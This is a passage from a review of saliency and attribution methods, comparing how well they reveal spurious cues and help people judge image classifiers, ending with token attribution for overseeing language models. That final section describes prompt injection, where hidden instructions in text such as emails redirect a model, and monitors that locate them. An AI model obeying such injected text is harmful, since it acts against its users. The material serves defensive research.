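The first column should be high, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that all four methods can reveal a visible cue if the auditor knows about the cue and has images that contain it. The second column should be low, because a normal network doesn't use the tag, but on the dog photographs the two columns are almost equal. For the gradient, the normal network's maps matched the tag slightly better than the spurious network's. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound model relies on it. All four methods had this problem, and they also did poorly at revealing the blurred background.

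The third column is for an auditor who has only images without the tag. A high value means that the spurious network's maps look much like a normal network's, so they wouldn't alert the auditor. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal unknown cues. That fits the high values for guided backpropagation, but by their rule of thumb a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so the other methods' maps did differ between the two networks. This difference may be no larger than the difference between two normal networks with different random seeds. Unlike raw similarity, Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score corrects for this variation between normal networks.

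The ranking also depends on what the auditor knows. Guided backpropagation did best when the auditor knew about the tag, but it was the least likely to alert an auditor who didn't.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a model before, and only some received a warning about possible cues. SmoothGrad was the only attribution method in this part. The other explanations were TCAV, which measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user names, and a list of the most influential training images.

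| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

By median rating, only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious model, so Adebayo and colleagues judge SmoothGrad ineffective. Its maps may have had some value, since they lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3 and left the normal model at 4. But a neutral rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from deploying the model. The study tested no other attribution method on people, so it does not show whether Grad-CAM, for instance, would have done better.

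A program may find differences that people miss. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks for each of three cues on simple pictures of shapes. They trained a classifier to recognise the spurious networks from their Integrated Gradients maps and tested it on networks it had not seen. Its accuracy was 72% to 83% on one dataset and at least 98.7% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it did just as well with images that came from unaffected classes and didn't contain the cue, even though people would see nothing unusual in those maps.

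This shows that the maps contain information about the fault, but the classifier had already learned from 70 networks with the same cue. An auditor facing a new fault would have no such examples. The result also applies only to Integrated Gradients maps.

Cardozo and colleagues also tested the similarity measures from the earlier study on artificial maps. Maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for matching a known cue, compared with 1 for perfect maps, so a high score on this measure means little without a baseline. Developers can deliberately make a model's explanations misleading, so a normal-looking map is weak evidence that an untrusted model is sound.

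### Whether better scores mean more help for people

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether a network had labelled images correctly. Everyone saw the image, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that best supports the label. Others saw a heatmap of the most noticeable object, made without using the classifier, and others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements on a mix of ordinary images and images altered to fool the network.

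| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object heatmap, no classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal Perturbation had the highest average of the three heatmaps on ImageNet, though the difference was not significant. It had the lowest average on dog breeds, where it did significantly worse than showing the confidence alone. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, heatmaps helped people, but so did the heatmap that ignored the classifier. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object instead of explaining the network.

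Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether people did better on images where the map matched a hand-drawn box around the object. For three common metrics of this match, the correlation with human accuracy was at most 0.22, and for most combinations of method and dataset it was close to zero. These metrics measure plausibility, so the result doesn't extend to deletion tests. The study also compared images within each method, not one method with another. Nguyen and colleagues left out gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP maps because these looked too noisy in a pilot study.

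*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods in experiments with 1,150 participants. Each participant studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps, and repeated this twice with more examples. A method's usefulness is the accuracy of participants who studied its maps divided by the accuracy of those who never saw maps, so a value above 1 means the maps helped.

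The three tasks were to understand a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, to learn how a model separates two families of leaves, and to understand why a model confuses two kinds of fox.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
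| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly in two tasks, and Colin and colleagues call it the most useful overall. But the ranking of methods did not transfer between tasks. The rank correlation between the husky and leaf tasks is about −0.13, and Grad-CAM ranked first on the husky task and last on the fox task, where no method helped.

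The method with the best metric score did not help people most. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the top scorers on the deletion test. The deletion test is an unreliable measure of faithfulness, so this does not prove that faithful maps are useless to people. But a developer who chose a method by its deletion score could easily have given people one of the less helpful maps.

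Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know which feature of the ears matters. Maps also helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. But the study used only three tasks, so some other difference between them could also explain the pattern.

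### Token attribution for overseeing language models

*Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of work on language models, covers the use of attribution methods to find the tokens behind poisoned prompts and biased answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, describes these methods as useful for debugging and initial audits, but not enough on their own when an auditor needs to know how the model processes its input.

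Some of the new tools use a single method. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace each token with similar ones, sample many answers and measure how much the distribution of answers changes. In one example, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. They rely on illustrative examples because they think their task doesn't suit benchmark comparisons, so it is unclear whether another method would have flagged the name.

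Much of the other work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the model reads, such as an email. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a defence based on leave-one-out attribution, a form of occlusion applied to passages of text. The defence activates when untrusted text appears to override the user's request.

*PromptLocate* (2025) adapted and compared several attribution methods for locating injected text, including ones that keep a single passage, remove a single passage (leave-one-out), or average over many combinations. None was accurate enough. One reason is that an injected instruction can make a model fail its original task even if the model doesn't carry out the instruction, which makes the scores less informative. These methods calculate their scores differently, so their shared failure is better evidence of a general difficulty than a failure of leave-one-out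 alone would be.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) reports another shared failure, this time in finding the passages in a conversation that led a model to give an unsafe reply. On 146 conversations with Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-32B, Integrated Gradients had an AUROC of 0.53 and Gradient times Input 0.52, both close to chance, while a probe trained to find such passages reached 0.94. The comparison is uneven because the attribution methods had no such training. The two methods are also closely related, and Integrated Gradients used only one reference input, so their joint failure is weak evidence about how occlusion or LIME would perform.

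*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) covers a wider range of methods, including occlusion, LIME and Gradient times Input, on six language models. But it uses four tests of faithfulness, not an oversight task. The user studies on images give reason to doubt that its results would predict which method helps an overseer most.

Even an unreliable attribution method can be good enough for a monitor. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) averages a language model's attention over all its layers and heads (the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights). It then passes the short stretches of text that receive the most attention, along with some of the text around them, to a second language model that looks for injected instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools, this reduced the success rate of two attacks from 22% to 1% or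 less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%.

Yet *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes plain averages of attention as unreliable for attribution. Its method instead learns how much weight to give each attention head, and matches the results of methods that remove many pieces of text, with much less computation. The two findings are compatible because AgentWatcher doesn't need an accurate score for every token. It works as long as the excerpts include the injected instruction, and the second model can ignore the rest.
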